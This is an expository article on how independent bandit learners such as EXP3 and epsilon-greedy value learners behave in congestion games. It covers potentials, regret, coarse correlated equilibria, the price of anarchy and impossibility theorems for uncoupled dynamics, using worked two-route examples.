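# Congestion games played by independent bandit learners: when play settles and when it oscillates

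## Congestion games and bandit learners

A congestion game is a mathematical model of competition for shared resources. Each player chooses some of the resources, and each resource gets worse as more players use it. Drivers choosing a road between two towns play such a game, as do computers choosing a link for their data. The American economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the model in 1973. Economists, traffic engineers and computer scientists have since used it to work out what outcomes selfish choices produce and how much they harm the players as a group.

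Much of that theory concerns equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Whether players who know very little would ever reach one is a separate question. A commuter knows how long this morning's drive took, but not how long the other road would have taken or how many people were deciding between the two. Computer scientists model such a player as a bandit learner, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several actions and learns only from the result of the action it picked. When every player is a bandit learner, each player's results depend on what the others try, and all of them are revising their choices at once. Sometimes play settles at an equilibrium, and sometimes it swings from one crowded road to the other for as long as the game goes on. Which of these happens can depend on a single number in the learning rule.

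### The game and its equilibria

A congestion game has $n$ players and a finite set $E$ of resources. Each player $i$ has a list of allowed strategies, and each strategy is a set of resources: for a driver, the stretches of road that make up one route. Once everybody has chosen, the load $\ell_e$ of resource $e$ is the number of players using it, and each of those users pays the same cost $c_e(\ell_e)$. Write $s$ for the profile, the full list of everybody's choices. Player $i$ then pays

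$$C_i(s)=\sum_{e\in s_i} c_e(\ell_e(s)).$$

The cost of a resource depends on how many players use it and never on who they are.

The smallest interesting case has two players and two routes, A and B. Each player's cost is half the number of players on their route, so it is 0.5 for a player alone on a route and 1 for each player when they share one. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) uses this game as an innocuous example in which a standard learning rule goes wrong.

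A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is pure if no player randomises. The two-route game has two pure equilibria, one with player 1 on A and player 2 on B, and the other with the routes swapped. Both are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse, in this case by raising their own cost from 0.5 to 1. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses a route by tossing a fair coin. Against such an opponent, either route has an expected cost of 0.75 (0.5 half the time and 1 the other half), so every strategy does equally well. Neither player therefore has an incentive to keep randomising, and one who took A every day would do no worse until the opponent noticed.

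The mixed equilibrium in this example is an instance of a general result. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, prove that if all players have the same strategies and every cost strictly rises with load, there is exactly one equilibrium in which all players use any given resource with the same probability. They measure how far a profile is from equilibrium by the largest amount that any player could reduce their expected cost by changing strategy alone. If both players choose A with probability 0.6, route A has an expected cost of 0.8 and route B 0.7. Each player's expected cost is 0.76, which they could reduce by 0.06 by always taking B, so the profile is an approximate equilibrium with 0.06 as the stated small amount.

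### Rosenthal's potential

Plenty of games have no pure equilibrium at all. Rosenthal's theorem is that every congestion game has one, and the proof rests on a single number for each profile, the potential:

$$\Phi(s)=\sum_{e\in E}\ \sum_{j=1}^{\ell_e(s)} c_e(j).$$

The formula adds up the costs that users would face on arrival if they joined each resource one after another. A route with two users contributes 0.5 for the first arrival and 1 for the second. Both users actually face a cost of 1, so the potential differs from the total cost.

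| Outcome | Cost to each player | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player on each route | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both players on the same route | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Now let player $i$ alone switch from strategy $s_i$ to $s_i'$. Resources that belong to both strategies, or to neither, keep their load. A resource that the player leaves loses one user, which strikes out the last term of its inner sum, $c_e(\ell_e)$. That is exactly what the player had been paying there. A resource that the player joins gains the term $c_e(\ell_e+1)$, which is exactly what the player now pays there. Adding up,

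$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=C_i(s')-C_i(s).$$

When one player switches to a strategy with a lower cost and the others don't move, the potential falls by exactly as much as that player's cost does. In the two-route game, a player who leaves a shared route lowers their cost by 0.5, and the potential drops from 1.5 to 1.

Game theorists call this one-at-a-time process better-response dynamics. A finite game has finitely many profiles, and the potential falls at every step, so no profile can repeat. The process must therefore stop, and it can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player has an improving move. This holds whatever order the players move in, even if they don't pick their best improvement and costs don't rise with load. However, the users must be interchangeable. If a lorry adds more congestion than a motorcycle, the charge at arrival depends on who came first, and some games of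 that kind have no pure equilibrium.

In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called games with such a function potential games and proved the converse of Rosenthal's result, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game. Theorems about one class therefore apply to the other, which is useful because much of the work on learning is about potential games in general.

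Play that is guaranteed to settle eventually may still take a long time to do so. As Michou and colleagues recount, finding a pure equilibrium of a general congestion game is complete for PLS, the class of problems that involve finding a solution no small change can improve. A fast method for congestion games would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Finding an equilibrium that is approximate in a multiplicative sense is also hard. Some special cases are easy, such as network games in which all players travel between the same two points.

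For players who randomise, the potential is its average over their random choices. In the two-route game this average is 1 plus half the probability that the players share a route, so it is 1.25 when both toss a fair coin. It rises if both lean towards A by the same amount, because they share more often, and falls if one leans towards A and the other towards B. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle, a minimum in one direction and a maximum in another, and a small disagreement between the players is enough to start the descent to a pure equilibrium. Michou and colleagues show that the same shape appears in every congestion game of the kind they study, at any profile where the players' probabilities agree.

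### When players move at the same time

Every step of Rosenthal's proof compares two profiles that differ in one player's choice, so its conclusion can fail when players move simultaneously. When both players are on route A, each incurs a cost of 1 and correctly sees that B is empty and that moving there alone would cost 0.5. Both move, so each now incurs a cost of 1 on B, and they move back for the same reason. Palaiopanos and colleagues use this endless switching as the intuition for why learning rules with large steps fail.

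Each player's move, taken alone, would lower the potential by 0.5, so the two moves together would lower it by 1 if their effects simply added. Instead, the potential stays at 1.5. The difference of 1 is an interaction term, which arises because both players arrive on B and each raises the cost that the other had expected. This term is present whenever two players change their use of the same resource in the same round. Rosenthal's equation omits it because the equation allows only one player to move at a time.

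Players who cannot communicate, such as drivers or data packets, will adjust their choices at the same time. Taking turns, or having a coordinator pick one player at random each round, would avoid this but is impractical in such settings. The hope is then that each player shifts its probabilities only slightly per round, so that the interaction between the shifts stays small compared with the individual savings. The section on step size discusses how small the shifts must be.

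### The bandit problem and regret

The players in the jumping example knew the cost of the empty route, but a bandit learner finds out a route's cost only by taking it. The term comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, and the standard example is a gambler choosing which of several machines to play next. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient, and to Herbert Robbins's 1952 formulation. Each play affects the gambler's immediate winnings and gives information about only the machine played. A gambler who always plays the machine that looks best may never discover a better one, while a gambler who keeps sampling them all wastes coins on bad machines.

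In Robbins's version, each machine pays out at random from a fixed distribution, so a patient player can find the best one and keep playing it. In a congestion game, the cost of a route changes with the number of other players using it. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) uses a similar case as motivation, in which a sender picks a route for packets through a network and learns only what the transmission cost. The paper makes no assumptions about how payoffs are generated and allows an adversary to choose them. Other players who respond to one's past behaviour count as such an adversary, even if they mean no harm. Alfredo Baños had already studied a player who repeats an unknown game and sees only personal payoffs in 1968, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that this problem is the same as the bandit problem against an adversary that reacts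 to the player's past choices.

Against an adversary nobody can promise low cost, because the adversary might make every action expensive. The usual yardstick is regret, a player's total cost minus the total cost of the best single fixed action in hindsight, against the same play by others. Over $T$ rounds, with $a_t$ the action played in round $t$ and $c_t(a)$ the cost that action $a$ would have had in that round,

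$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a_t)-\min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a).$$

If the two players who jump between A and B do so for 100 rounds, each incurs a cost of 1 per round, for a total of 100. If one of them had stayed on A while the other jumped exactly as before, that player's cost would have been 1 in 50 rounds and 0.5 in the other 50, for a total of 75, so each player's regret is 25.

Regret holds the other players' actions fixed, but those actions can depend on what the learner does. If one player had stayed on A, the other would have moved to B after the first round and remained there, and the player on A would have had a cost of 50.5. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the interpretation of regret ambiguous in this setting for this reason. A learner with low regret has done well given what the others did, but might have done better by playing in a way that changed what they did.

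### What "decentralised" means

Nearly all papers in this field describe their players as independent or decentralised, but they mean different things by these words. In the strict sense used from here on, players do not communicate, know nothing about the game, and see only their own payoffs. Heliou, Cohen and Mertikopoulos (2017), in *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games*, likewise define the bandit case as one where players observe only their realised payoffs. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave $N$-person games*, add that such players may not even know they are playing a game. A low-regret learning rule is the sensible choice for them because its guarantee holds however the payoffs are generated.

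Other work relaxes some of the conditions. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) calls learning "fully decentralized" when players update simultaneously from their own realised costs. It contrasts this with an earlier method that must centrally compute an approximate equilibrium of a large game at every iteration. The algorithm of Michou and colleagues needs no messages between players, but each player must know how many players there are and which strategies they share, see the load on every resource it uses, and run a rule with an extra term that draws all the players towards the same probabilities.

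Whether that is still independent learning depends on what one wants from the theory. *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (2024) separates two lines of research. In one, researchers design an algorithm that will reach equilibrium, and players adopt it knowing that they are in a game. In the other, players run a simple all-purpose rule "without being conscious that they are playing this game", and the researcher works out what follows. A convergence theorem of the first kind can be good engineering but give no information about commuters. The paper also shows that unawareness and bandit feedback are separate assumptions, because its players are unaware of the game but update from the realised actions of all the others.

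### Exponential weights with bandit feedback

Auer and colleagues devised EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version for costs, a learner keeps a running estimate $L(a)$ of what each action $a$ would have cost so far, starting at zero. In each round the learner does the following:

1. Give each action the probability $p(a)=e^{-\eta L(a)}/\sum_b e^{-\eta L(b)}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
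2. Draw an action from these probabilities, play it, and observe its cost $c$.
3. Add $c/p(a)$ to the total of the action played. Leave the other totals alone.

Dividing by $p(a)$ makes up for the rounds in which the learner did not play the action and so did not observe its cost. If the learner plays an action one time in ten, the estimate is ten times the action's cost when it is played and zero otherwise, which is correct on average. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as turning bandit feedback into an imaginary version of full information. The estimate can still be wildly wrong in any one round, and this problem, which the section on feedback discusses, gets worse as $p(a)$ shrinks.

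With $K$ actions, $T$ rounds, costs between 0 and 1 and step size $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(TK)}$, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the algorithm's pseudo-regret is at most $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$. Pseudo-regret is a slightly weaker notion than regret, because it compares the player with the action that is best in expectation. For two routes and 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.008 and the bound is about 167, or less than 0.02 per round, whatever the other players do. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than $\sqrt{TK}/20$, which leaves little room for improvement. However, Bravo and colleagues stress that players with low regret may still cycle, even when they get far better feedback than bandit learners do.

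In this example of one round of the two-route game, $\eta=0.5$, which is much larger than the theorem's recommended value but makes the change in probabilities easy to see. Both players start with probability 0.5 on each route, and both happen to draw A. The load is 2, so each incurs a loss of 1. Each adds $1/0.5=2$ to its total for A and nothing to its total for B. The weight of A becomes $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ against 1 for B, so the new probabilities are about 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. Shifting toward B is sensible for each player alone, but because both do it, the chance that they share a route in the next round rises from 0.5 to about 0.61.

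A lucky first draw pushes the players away from the equilibrium they landed on. Suppose player 1 draws A and player 2 draws B, which is a pure equilibrium where each has a cost of 0.5. Player 1 adds $0.5/0.5=1$ to its total for A, and its probability of playing A again falls to about 0.38. Player 2 likewise becomes less likely to play B. Both shift away because the route they did not take still has an estimated cost of zero. The error averages out, because when a player's opponent stays on B, playing B adds twice as much to the player's total for B as playing A adds to its total for A. After one round, though, both players lean towards the opposite equilibrium, with player 1 on B and player 2 on A.

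Auer and colleagues' original algorithm also differs in using rewards and mixing in a uniform distribution, so that a learner plays action $a$ with probability $(1-\gamma)$ times $a$'s share of the weights plus $\gamma/K$. They explain that without this mixing, a few bad early results might make the learner abandon an action that later becomes good. In their version, $\gamma$ also scales the weight update, so it sets both the exploration rate and the step size. Later versions use a separate parameter for each, which is helpful in a game because the two have different effects there.

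### Greedy value learning

Epsilon-greedy value learning is cruder, and reinforcement learning practitioners use it often. A learner keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of the cost of each action.

1. With probability $\varepsilon$, the exploration rate, pick an action uniformly at random. Otherwise pick the action with the lowest estimate.
2. Play it and observe its cost $c$.
3. Replace $Q(a)$ by $Q(a)+\alpha\,(c-Q(a))$ for the action played. Leave the other estimates alone.

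Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, study populations of such learners on a small road network. Q-learning is a general method for environments that pass through different states. With no state to track, it reduces to the three lines above. They hold both $\varepsilon$ and the step size $\alpha$ constant, arguing that a designer who expects conditions to change will want a learner that never stops adapting. With $\alpha=1$, the estimate is just the latest cost. With a smaller $\alpha$, it is a moving average that gives older results less weight, and if the true cost jumps to a new value, the estimate needs about $1/\alpha$ observations to catch up. This rule of thumb applies when the cost then stays fixed, but in a congestion game the cost keeps changing because the other players are adjusting their own estimates.

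Constant exploration also makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose the opponent always plays B. A learner with $\varepsilon=0.1$ soon finds that A is better but still plays B one round in twenty, adding 0.5 to its regret each time. Over 10,000 rounds that comes to 250, well above the EXP3 bound of 167.

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, if both players start with estimated costs of 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, each picks A with probability 0.95, so they share it about 90 per cent of the time. When they do, each incurs a cost of 1 and raises its estimate for A from 0.6 to 0.64, while its estimate for B stays at 0.8. A still has the lower estimate, so each player chooses it again with probability 0.95, whereas the EXP3 players above shifted most of their probability to B after a single bad result.

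If neither player randomly picks B, seven rounds together on A raise their estimates of its cost to about 0.81, just above the 0.8 for B, and both switch in the eighth round. There they each incur a cost of 1, which raises their estimates for B to 0.82, so both return to A. From then on they change routes every round, like the players who responded perfectly to each other. A random pick can prevent this. The chance that at least one player picks B during the seven rounds is slightly above one half, and after that the two players' estimates differ. For instance, a player who randomly picks B in the second round later switches to B one round before the other would have and finds it empty, which puts the pair in a pure equilibrium.

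### The price of anarchy

Even when selfish players reach equilibrium, their total travel time may be longer than necessary. Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920. A thousand drivers travel from one town to another. The wide road takes 1 minute however many use it, and the narrow road takes $x/1000$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so no driver has a reason to leave it. If all thousand take it, each spends 1 minute, for a total of 1,000 minutes. If 500 drivers took the wide road instead, they would spend 500 minutes in total and the 500 on the narrow road would spend 250, for a total of 750 minutes, the lowest possible.

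The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In Pigou's example it is 1000/750, or 4/3. In the two-route game it depends on which equilibria are included. The pure equilibria have a total cost of 1, which is also the minimum, so the price of anarchy is 1 if only they are included. Including the mixed equilibrium, in which both players toss coins, raises it to 1.5 because the expected total cost is then 1.5. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that the price of anarchy never exceeds 2.5 in congestion games with linear costs where each player adds one unit of load.

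That ceiling also applies to players who never reach a Nash equilibrium. If every player's regret per round goes to zero, the time-average of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint choices under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Palaiopanos and colleagues point out that price-of-anarchy bounds of this sort also hold for such equilibria. Low regret therefore limits average inefficiency but does not guarantee that play will settle.

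Players whose regret does not shrink have no such guarantee. The pair who jump between A and B together incur a cost of 2 in every round, more than at any equilibrium of their game. Oscillation can also lower costs. In the network that Carissimo and colleagues study, every driver takes a shortcut at equilibrium and incurs a cost of 2, although each would incur only 1.5 if they split between the two outer routes. Some of the learning populations in the study cycled without end and had a lower average cost than at equilibrium.

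## What it means for learning to settle

A researcher who reports that learners converge in a congestion game may be making any of five claims:

- Regret vanishes: every player's regret, divided by the number of rounds, goes to zero.
- The time-average converges: the running average of each player's strategies approaches an equilibrium.
- The best iterate converges: the record contains a round whose strategies are close to an equilibrium, and closer ones turn up as play goes on.
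- The last iterate converges: the strategies in round $t$ approach an equilibrium as $t$ grows.
- Average cost is low: the players' total cost, averaged over rounds, stays within a stated factor of the lowest possible.

A commuter would count only last-iterate convergence as settling. Researchers prove the other claims because they are easier to prove and are enough for some applications.

The two-route game, in which a player's loss is 0.5 when alone on a route and 1 when sharing it, is enough to distinguish the five meanings of settling. Each row below is a pattern that the two players repeat forever, with player 1's route first.

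| Repeated pattern | Regret per round | Average of each player's choices | Rounds at a pure equilibrium | Do the choices settle? | Total cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B) | 0 | a pure equilibrium | all | yes | 1 |
| (A,B), (A,B), (A,B), (B,A) | −0.125 | not an equilibrium | all | no | 1 |
| (A,A), (A,B), (B,B), (B,A) | 0 | the mixed equilibrium | half | no | 1.5 |
| (A,A), (B,B) | 0.25 | the mixed equilibrium | none | no | 2 |

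In the cycle (A,A), (A,B), (B,B), (B,A), each player has costs of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, a total of 3. Player 2 plays A, B, B, A. If player 1 had stayed on A throughout, the costs would have been 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which is also 3, and staying on B would have cost 3 too. The same is true for player 2, so neither player has any regret. The players repeat this cycle forever, but all four combinations of routes come up equally often, as they would if both players chose by tossing coins.

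In this cycle, player 2 moves sensibly, always leaving a shared route for an empty one. Player 1 leaves a route it has to itself to join player 2, which raises its cost by 0.5 each time. Rosenthal's players, who move one at a time, would never make such a move. Player 1's regret doesn't reflect this mistake because it compares player 1's cost only with the cost of staying on one route throughout. If player 1 spotted the pattern and always took the route player 2 wasn't on, its cost would be 0.5 in every round.

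The players who switch together every round each have regret of 0.25 per round, yet each player's average play exactly matches the mixed equilibrium. Average play can therefore look like equilibrium while both players do as badly as the game allows. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues found the same thing in large populations, where even chaotic play can average out to the equilibrium split (discussed in the section on step size).

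The pattern with three rounds of (A,B) to one of (B,A) has the opposite problem. Every round is a pure equilibrium, but the average of those rounds is not an equilibrium. On average, player 1 takes A three quarters of the time and player 2 takes it one quarter of the time. If the players randomised independently with those probabilities, each would have an expected cost of about 0.69, and either could reduce it to 0.625 by always taking the route they use more often.

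### From regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

What vanishing regret does deliver is a statement about the joint record of play, which keeps track of which choices occurred together. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues describe it as a folk result, and the proof is short. Let $\mu_T(s)$ be the share of the first $T$ rounds in which the players chose profile $s$, and let $(a,s_{-i})$ be that profile with player $i$'s choice replaced by $a$. Then for every player $i$ and every fixed action $a$,

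$$\sum_s \mu_T(s)\,\big[C_i(s)-C_i(a,s_{-i})\big]=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[C_i(s^t)-C_i(a,s^t_{-i})\big]\le\frac{R^i_T}{T}.$$

The equality groups identical rounds together, and the inequality holds because regret compares the player with the best fixed action. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution for which the left-hand side is at most zero for every player and every action. The record therefore violates each condition by at most the player's regret per round. There are finitely many conditions and each is linear in $\mu_T$, so any limit of the record satisfies all of them as regret per round goes to zero. The distance from the record to the set of coarse correlated equilibria then also goes to zero.

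EXP3's regret bound also holds in a game, so play can approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium even with bandit feedback. After 10,000 rounds of the two-route game, the record of play, averaged over the players' random draws, is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within about 0.017.

The result concerns a set of distributions, and the record of play can keep moving within that set. In the two-route game, the conditions imply that a distribution belongs to the set exactly when neither shared outcome, (A,A) or (B,B), is more likely than either separate outcome, (A,B) or (B,A). Always taking different routes therefore qualifies, as does each player choosing by an independent fair coin toss, and so does any mixture of the two. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, stress that the result gives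 no information about the last iterate, and that no-regret players can fail to reach Nash equilibrium even in potential games.

The set can also include play of strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies for which some alternative costs less whatever the other players do. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that in some congestion games with linear costs, players using certain no-regret learning rules all play a strictly dominated strategy in every round.

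Adding a pointless detour to the two-route game shows how this can happen. Suppose each player can take either route directly or with a detour that adds 0.1 to the cost. The players take separate routes, swap them every round, and always take the detour, so each has a cost of 0.6 per round. A player who stuck to one direct route would meet the other half the time and have an average cost of 0.75. Both players therefore have negative regret, because coordinating lowers their costs by more than the detour raises them, even though each could save 0.1 per round by skipping the detour.

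Piliouras and colleagues chose their rules to produce this behaviour, and common rules would not sustain it. Under exponential weights with full feedback, the detour's probability relative to the direct route is multiplied by $e^{-0.1\eta}$ every round. Low regret alone therefore doesn't rule out such odd play, and the particular learning rule has to.

Swap regret is a stricter benchmark that measures how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Taking the detour would produce swap regret. But players with low swap regret may still not settle. Piliouras and colleagues construct a six-player game, outside the congestion class, in which swap regret per round shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ and the time-average of play converges to a Nash equilibrium, while the strategies themselves follow a chaotic path.

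### Good rounds and last rounds

Best-iterate convergence is a weak result because it requires only that some round so far be close to a Nash equilibrium. Two players who toss a coin every round to choose between two routes never settle, yet the chance that they fail to land on separate routes within ten rounds is only one in 1,024. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, observe that in any game, players who jump to a uniformly random point each round will eventually come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long. Best-iterate convergence helps a researcher compute an equilibrium, because the researcher can check how much each player could save by switching in each round. A bandit learner can't make that check, so it can't tell which round to keep.

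Some results guarantee that play is close to equilibrium in most rounds. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) studied routing with so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic. If all the drivers have low regret, then in most rounds their average cost is close to that of the lowest-cost paths available in the same traffic. How quickly this happens depends on their regret and on how steeply costs rise with load. Chen and Lu (2016), in *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games*, point out that the remaining rounds can come at any time, so traffic can still be far from equilibrium in some very late round.

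In one process studied outside congestion games, players spend most of their time near a Nash equilibrium but leave its neighbourhood infinitely often. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) cites work by Dean Foster and Peyton Young for this result.

Last-iterate convergence concerns players' strategies, not the routes they end up taking. Two players who reach the mixed equilibrium and keep choosing routes by fair coin toss have converged in this sense, although the traffic changes from day to day. The routes stop changing only if the strategies converge to a pure equilibrium.

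A learner that has stopped changing may not be at an equilibrium either. Anagnostides and colleagues call such points spurious fixed points, and they arise because some learning rules sum all past costs. Suppose a learner uses exponential weights with full feedback and step size 0.1, and the other player spends 1,000 rounds on B. The learner's total cost for B is then 500 higher than its total for A, and its probability of playing B is about $e^{-50}$. If the other player now moves to A for good, B becomes the better route, but the two totals take another 1,000 rounds to become equal. For nearly all that time, the learner's probabilities barely change and it stays on the wrong route.

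### Low cost without convergence

In the two-route game, vanishing regret limits the total cost. However one player splits the rounds between the routes, the other would have an average cost of at most 0.75 by sticking to the route the first player uses less. A player with vanishing regret does no worse than this in the long run, so the pair's total cost averages at most 1.5 per round, which is 1.5 times the minimum. The four-round cycle has exactly this average cost.

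Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007) turned the idea into a general measure in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*. The price of total anarchy is the highest average total cost of any record of play in which every player's regret vanishes, divided by the lowest possible total cost. It is never below the price of anarchy, because players at a Nash equilibrium have zero regret. They proved that the two are equal for congestion games with linear costs, so the worst-case bound for equilibria also holds for players whose regret vanishes, even if their play never converges.

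Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, explained why so many cost bounds carry over in this way. Write $C(s)$ for the total cost of profile $s$. Roughgarden calls a game $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if any pair of profiles, $s^*$ and $s$, satisfies

$$\lambda\,C(s^*)+\mu\,C(s)\ \ge\ \sum_i C_i(s^*_i,s_{-i}).$$

The sum on the right adds up the cost each player would have after switching alone from their choice in $s$ to their choice in $s^*$. The condition limits how much the other players' choices can hurt any one player.

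Now let $s^*$ be the cheapest profile. No player's regret against always playing $s^*_i$ exceeds $R^i_T$, so

$$\sum_t C(s^t)\le\sum_t\sum_i C_i(s^*_i,s^t_{-i})+\sum_i R^i_T\le\sum_t\big[\lambda\,C(s^*)+\mu\,C(s^t)\big]+\sum_i R^i_T.$$

If $\mu<1$, collecting the terms in $C(s^t)$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t C(s^t)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*)+\frac{1}{(1-\mu)T}\sum_i R^i_T.$$

The second term goes to zero as regret per round does. The proof requires only that each player does about as well as they would have by sticking to their part of the best plan, which they don't have to know. It doesn't rely on an equilibrium.

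For linear costs $c_e(x)=a_ex+b_e$ with non-negative $a_e$ and $b_e$, the constants are $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$. Suppose a resource has $z$ users in $s$ and $y$ users in $s^*$. If each of the $y$ users switched to it alone from $s$, each would find at most $z+1$ users there, including itself, so their total cost on the resource would be at most $a_ey(z+1)+b_ey$. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias observed that $y(z+1)\le\frac53y^2+\frac13z^2$ for all non-negative whole numbers $y$ and $z$. Applying this to each resource and summing gives the smoothness condition. The resulting upper bound on the price of anarchy is $\frac{5/3}{1-1/3}=\frac52$, which now extends to every no-regret record.

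The ceiling applies to every congestion game with such costs, whatever its size, so it can be very loose for a particular game. In the two-route game, the ceiling is a total cost of 2.5 per round, but the total is only 2 even when the players always share a route.

It also depends on how one measures cost. Blum and colleagues studied parallel links, measuring cost by the load on the most crowded link instead of the sum of everyone's costs. With two links, the worst-case ratio to the optimum is 3/2 for both no-regret play and equilibria. With $n$ links, no-regret play can be worse than the optimum by a factor of order $\sqrt n$, far more than equilibria can be.

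Another limit is that the guarantee is informative only once the regret term has become small. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) shows that when many players share the roads, this can take arbitrarily long, and the cost in the meantime can be as high as the game permits.

A more basic complaint, from Piliouras and colleagues, is that the ratio depends on how one writes down the costs. If both players in the two-route game also had a ten-minute walk to the car, their total cost at the mixed equilibrium would be 21.5, against a minimum of 21. The ratio would fall from 1.5 to about 1.02, although neither player's reasons for choosing a route would have changed.

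The same sensitivity works in the other direction when $b_e$ is negative, which can happen for ordinary costs. A machine that takes one second for the first task and two seconds for each later one, because it has to cool down in between, has cost $2x-1$. Piliouras and colleagues find that the price of anarchy is unbounded once such costs are allowed. For any $w$ above 1, there is a game with two players and two strategies each in which one pure equilibrium costs each player 1 and the other costs each player $w$.

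They also argue that the classical bound is too pessimistic about learning. In the standard examples that reach 5/2, the bad equilibrium is unstable, and smooth learning rules approach it only from a set of starting points with zero volume. Both points seem right, and they bear on different uses of the bound. The 5/2 guarantee holds for any players with low regret, provided the costs have the assumed form, but it is of little help in predicting the total cost under a particular learning rule.

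### What uncoupled players cannot guarantee

If low regret doesn't make players settle, perhaps some cleverer rule would. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that there is a limit to what any rule can do when players don't know each other's payoffs. They call a learning process uncoupled if the change in a player's strategy may depend on everybody's current strategies and on the player's own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of the others. Their theorem has these premises:

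- Time is continuous, and each player's strategy follows a deterministic equation $\dot x_i=F_i(x;u_i)$, where $x$ is the current strategies of all players, $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff function and $F_i$ is continuously differentiable in $x$.
- The process has to work in a whole family of games. Each game in the family has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and the family contains every game whose payoffs are close enough to those of one particular game.
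- Working means converging to the equilibrium from every starting point. The equilibrium must also be stable in the standard sense that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of $F$ there, have negative real parts.

No uncoupled process satisfies all of this. One of the two proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993, in which three players each choose between two strategies. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose a strategy by tossing a fair coin.

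If we change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that player 3 is indifferent only when player 1 uses the first strategy with probability $y$ instead of one half, the equilibrium moves to $(y,\frac12,\frac12)$. A convergent process must stand still there. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled player 1 behaves the same way in both and must also stand still at $(y,\frac12,\frac12)$ in the original game. This holds for every $y$ near one half, so at the original equilibrium the derivative of player 1's rate of change with respect to player 1's own probability is zero. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. These three derivatives are the diagonal entries of the Jacobian. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero here, so they can't all have negative real parts.

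The argument relies only on players not knowing each other's payoffs. It doesn't assume that they are rational or try to improve their own payoffs. Some uncoupled processes do lead to correlated equilibria, and Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which an equilibrium without coordination can be reached only through a coordinated process.

A bandit learner knows even less than an uncoupled player, since it sees neither the others' strategies nor its own payoff function. The theorem still doesn't cover it, because it draws its actions at random, moves in separate rounds and keeps running totals from past rounds. Randomness and memory matter. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) proved in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability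 one in any game that has one.

In the two-route game, such a rule could be that each player repeats their route if the last two rounds were identical and that route was the best reply, and otherwise tosses a coin. Once each player has taken the same route twice in a row and the two routes differ, both players stay where they are for good. Every two rounds of coin tossing have at least a one-in-eight chance of producing this outcome. However, each player must see the other's choices, and the rule only searches until it succeeds, without protecting against high regret along the way.

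With even less memory, the impossibility result applies again, although convergence may rarely fail. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, when there are many players relative to the number of actions, one simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

### A game that defeats every deterministic rule

Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that players be uncoupled, so in their theorem the players may know everything about the game and even act on a common plan. The joint learning process may run in continuous time or in rounds, but it must be deterministic and continuous, and how strategies change must depend only on the current strategies. Every Nash equilibrium must also be a resting point, since no player there has a reason to move.

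A process converges if there is a continuous function $V$ of the strategies, called a Lyapunov function, that strictly decreases along the path from any point that isn't an equilibrium and is constant on each connected piece of the equilibrium set. The theorem is that some games have no process that converges in this sense.

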